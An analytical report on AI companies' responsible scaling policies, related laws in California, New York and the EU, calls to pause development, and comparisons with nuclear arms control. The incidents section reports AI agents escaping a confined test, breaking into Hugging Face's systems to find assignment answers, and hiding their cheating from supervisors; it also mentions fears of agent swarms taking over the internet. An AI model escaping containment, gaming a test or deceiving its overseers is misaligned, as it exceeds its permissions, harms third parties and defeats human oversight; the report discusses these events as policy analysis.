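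In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable aspect of its 2023 policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote said the company might also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

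Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

| Step | First version, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Numbered safety levels, with the higher ones left for later | Four: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI, and automated research |
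| Test | After every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | Published risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| Safeguard | A list for each level that Anthropic bound itself to meet | The company's own plans, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| If the safeguard is missing | Pause training or delay release | No unconditional promise to do either |

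The company therefore no longer makes its original promise to pause. It writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

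The meaning of catastrophe has also changed. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, while the current version refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Some of the thresholds are now more precise, however. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

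In place of binding safeguards, Anthropic sets public goals and reports whether it has met them. One goal was to build an internal system that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders, at finding ways around its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Public goals give outsiders more to check than the 2023 policy did, but a company that misses one only has to admit it and is not required to stop.

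### Laws built on the policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this practice into law. Large developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must publish a safety framework that explains their thresholds and safeguards, and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

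SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up another California law, which Fortune describes as calling for independent oversight of AI companies.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought it close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

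The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Since August 2025 it has required developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of an accompanying code of practice also promise not to proceed unless they judge the risks acceptable, which restores the fourth step as a voluntary commitment. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

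Of the three laws, only the European AI Act lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market. None sets a capability level at which development must stop. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

### The incidents of 2026 and the call to slow down

In July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a confined test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban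 Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had entered other companies' systems.

Sanders and Casar used the incidents to argue that the companies had broken their word. They recalled that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", if their models became too dangerous to operate safely.

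Amodei (2026) drew a more limited conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He was also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, because progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He thought the 2023 calls to slow down had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments to help companies coordinate a slower pace, and the United States to seek an understanding with China.

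Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development within days, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. But analysts and former government evaluators were suspicious, and said in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and the power to set their own safety rules.

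On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its share price jumped on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier, but now held back models by choice. The decision applied to releases, and Amodei had written in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

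### Positions in between

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he agreed that states should remain free to pass stricter laws.

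Casar has moved toward the same position from the opposite side. Reason reported that in November he described a ban on only recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would still let companies improve their models through human work, which most of the stop proposals would not. It also differs from Amodei's speed limit, which would let AI do some of that work.

Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, had already urged Trump and Xi Jinping to make an enforceable deal to end the race.

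### Public opinion and the midterms

In a poll that FLI published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Tegmark announced that 95 per cent did not want a race to superintelligence, based on another 2025 finding that only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. That does not follow, because the other 95 per cent could include people who were undecided or who wanted regulated companies to race. The pollsters AP-NORC asked a simpler question in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and 64 per cent agreed that it was, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. Both polls show that Americans want more caution, but the second does not distinguish supporters of SB 53 from supporters of a ban.

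Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and industry-funded groups had done poorly. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. His administration has accepted some cooperation on safety. Amodei credits the administration with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends embedded evaluators for the whole industry. But in September Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

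## How far the arguments between the two AI camps match the nuclear ones

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have mostly asked whether governments could verify a treaty. In June 2026 Anthropic discussed a coordinated slowdown and warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) called this a proposal for "AI arms control". The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using experience from arms control to design AI inspections. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how the nuclear balance might be affected by a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks.

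No published source has yet compared the quarrel over scaling policies with Falk's objection to arms control, the Catholic bishops' letter or the freeze campaign, so those parallels are this report's interpretation.

### Whether scaling policies make dangerous development respectable

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, two writers linked to the London AI company Conjecture, accused supporters of scaling policies of helping to "safety-wash" the race to AGI. They said that many AI safety researchers privately wanted all progress toward AGI to stop but publicly praised the policies, which led politicians to conclude that there was an acceptable way to continue and that only a fringe wanted a halt. They also complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

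Falk says much the same about arms control, but he blames a method, while Leahy and Gabe accused people of lying. Readers disputed the accusation. One answered that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, and another doubted that most of the people accused wanted a halt at all.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft its policy, defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into the policies. Companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities until they met safety targets, and governments would then turn the promises into law. By the time a model might be able to seize control, its developer would have to stop unless it could show that it understood the model's workings well enough to rule this out.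 He thought voluntary promises would help because governments find it easy to act against a reckless 20 per cent once the other 80 per cent have agreed to a standard.

Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe had singled out for his silence, also supported the policies. But he wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation.

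Events have partly supported Hubinger. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that the policies had influenced laws in California, New York and Europe. It also said its own policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain results gave them little reason to.

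Hubinger had also expected companies to accept strict conditions for future models because they give up future profits more readily than present ones. This reasoning is weak because future profits eventually become present ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. It explained that a company might be unable to provide the safeguards alone, and cited a report in which RAND called the highest standard of security "currently not possible". OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

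The charge has since reached a much larger audience. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges. More than 1,000 people have signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Max Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. Some signatories evidently object to Anthropic's claims about itself without wanting a halt.

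Falk's objection also depends on regulation reducing the pressure for abolition, and there is little sign of this in AI. The movement to stop superintelligence was far stronger in 2026 than in 2023, although the leading companies had scaling policies for most of that time. It might have grown faster without those policies, but critics also cited the companies' broken or weakened promises as a reason for a ban.

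In another respect the objection is stronger against scaling policies than against arms control. Arms controllers accepted arsenals that already existed. If Schelling had refused to write about stable deterrence in 1960, the bombers would still have been on their airfields. Scaling policies govern systems that developers have yet to build, so accepting one means accepting new dangers as well as managing old ones. The contrast is only partial, since SALT allowed both superpowers to build new missiles, and companies already own models with dangerous abilities. But a developer who says that rivals will build the next system anyway is making a forecast, while arms controllers were responding to an existing Soviet arsenal.

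A developer can also make that forecast come true. Amodei argues that Anthropic's example raises standards elsewhere, partly because other companies copy whatever attracts good recruits. He admits that this works best when Anthropic leads the field, and that its lead makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz answers that if Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, encouraging rivals to imitate them doesn't justify encouraging those rivals to go faster.

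### Conditions that nobody outside can enforce

Like the bishops' letter, scaling policies accept something dangerous on stated conditions. A reader who supported the 2023 pause letter warned Hubinger that if a company judged for itself whether the conditions were met, competition would discourage it from pausing and then push it to end any pause as soon as possible. He wanted developers to have to prove to an outside body that it was safe to continue, and he didn't want anyone to assume in advance that they would succeed.

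Anthropic's later conduct supports much of this warning. When the company withdrew its promise to pause, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought it had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

The Catholic bishops had no means of enforcement either. When disappointed, the Vatican held to its condition and eventually condemned possession, whereas Anthropic revised its own and kept developing models. The parallel fails because the bishops were judging other people's weapons and lost no income by condemning them, while a developer that finds its own safeguards inadequate may have to withhold its main product. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised this conflict of interest when he questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and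 preparing to sell shares while Amodei proposed terms for slowing it.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and study how it trained its models. This would give outsiders more access than the bishops could arrange, since they had to rely on what the White House told them about its targets. But evaluators who can only check and report cannot stop a training run, whereas bank supervisors can call on a regulator's powers.

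Anthropic's pause, announced on 30 November, shows how far a company may go voluntarily. According to Nolan, the company postponed both the training and the release of its next model by at least six weeks, and may extend the delay in January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days.

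The difference would matter if models improved quickly. If each model could help build a stronger successor in 60 days, there would be about six generations a year. A 14-day wait for each generation would reduce this to about five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. Anthropic's trial is therefore a small part of what its chief executive thinks everyone should do, which is what one would expect if Christiano was right about voluntary promises. However, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. A six-week delay is too short to prove much, but it did not bring the commercial harm that developers cite as their reason for refusing to pause alone.

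### Hidden computers and cheaper methods

A ban on superintelligence would face a risk similar to nuclear breakout. Somebody might continue research in secret, or learn to build a forbidden system with less computing power than inspectors look for.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would restrict both computing power and research. He cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. About half of the advances had required the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or some 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, to develop. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and they fall below the draft treaty's monitoring thresholds.

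Small improvements in training methods add up. If they tripled efficiency each year, then after three years a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would achieve what now takes 27 times as many, which is more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. A fixed ceiling on computing power would therefore fail unless the treaty also slowed research.

Scher thinks it could. He guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in the same proportion, the 27-fold gain would take at least 30 years instead of three. The estimate is speculative, as he admits, and the people who carried on might be the most capable or the best protected. But secret researchers would have other difficulties. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so they would eventually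 need larger numbers of chips, which are easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

He lists 28 ways to check compliance, several of which have precedents in arms control or nuclear regulation:

- **Whistleblowers.** Governments could offer rewards, and asylum for an informant's family. An American programme for reporting financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
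- **Surprise inspections.** The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand one at any site in another member's territory, but none ever has.
- **Resident inspectors.** American regulators have kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and a treaty could place them in AI companies.
- **Automated review.** An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked or corrupted it.

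Finding a secret data centre may be harder than checking a known one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images and suppliers' records, but concedes that inspectors would struggle to detect well-hidden centres, such as underwater ones, and training spread over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It covers detection but not enforcement, which Perkovich and Acton's study of nuclear abolition suggests may be the harder of the two.

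The nuclear comparison is misleading in several ways. Plutonium and enriched uranium have few other uses, while the chips that train a forbidden model also run ordinary businesses. Anyone can copy a finished model, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to question. These differences make a halt harder to verify than nuclear disarmament. But a halt also has two advantages. A hidden bomb is ready to use, whereas a hidden cluster of eight chips gives its owner only a chance to make progress. Inspectors also would not have to prove that anybody had destroyed a superintelligence, because nobody has one yet, though they would still have to trace the advanced chips that companies have already sold.

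The motive for cheating might differ too. A government that hid ten bombs would expect to control them. If the people who want to stop AI are right, a government that secretly built superintelligence would probably lose control of it and suffer with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but one that didn't would have the incentive Anthropic describes, that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

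### Whether asking for a stop helps the moderates

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates a radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make moderate demands look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole cause. Leahy and Gabe described AI safety researchers who feared a negative effect and kept quiet about wanting a halt, so that politicians would listen to them on smaller measures. The two writers thought moderates were instead making a halt harder to win. One reader replied that Leahy and Gabe were themselves providing a useful radical flank.

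Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, which they published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, with or without a radical group alongside it. The radicals increased support for the moderates, who looked less extreme by comparison. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical demands.

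A survey about real protests had a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that wanted to end new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to view Friends of the Earth more favourably than before. The survey had no comparison group, so other news could explain part of the change. Some tactics can also do harm. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that having an armed movement fight alongside them did not help the campaigns and was associated with lower participation.

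These studies offer little support to either AI camp. Campaigners for a halt have a radical demand but mostly use conventional tactics, such as open letters, lobbying and small marches. The experiments suggest that the demand alone will neither help the moderates much nor hurt them. However, they measured support for organisations, not whether legislators passed anything.

Moderate proposals can also fail, as one did in California. In 2024 legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence shortly after that, so its call cannot explain why he signed the second bill after vetoing the first.

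The events of 2026 fit a positive effect better, since Amodei called for a slower pace about ten days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban. But the attack on Hugging Face came before both events, and Amodei cited it as one of his reasons.

In the nuclear debate, demands for disarmament sometimes encouraged compromise and sometimes hindered it. The freeze campaign helped prompt Reagan's 1982 offer of deep missile cuts, but in Britain Labour's promise of unilateral disarmament drew attention away from Denis Healey's more popular idea of trading Polaris for Soviet cuts. The freeze was easier to answer with a compromise because it already asked both superpowers to act together.

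Neither case had an equivalent of Amodei, a leading moderate who also runs one of the companies that the radicals want to stop. Healey, for example, did not run a missile company. When an AI company responds to protest by asking for regulation, it may be making a real concession, but it may also be seeking rules that suit it better than its competitors. Protest can therefore make regulation easier to pass while giving the companies more influence over its content.
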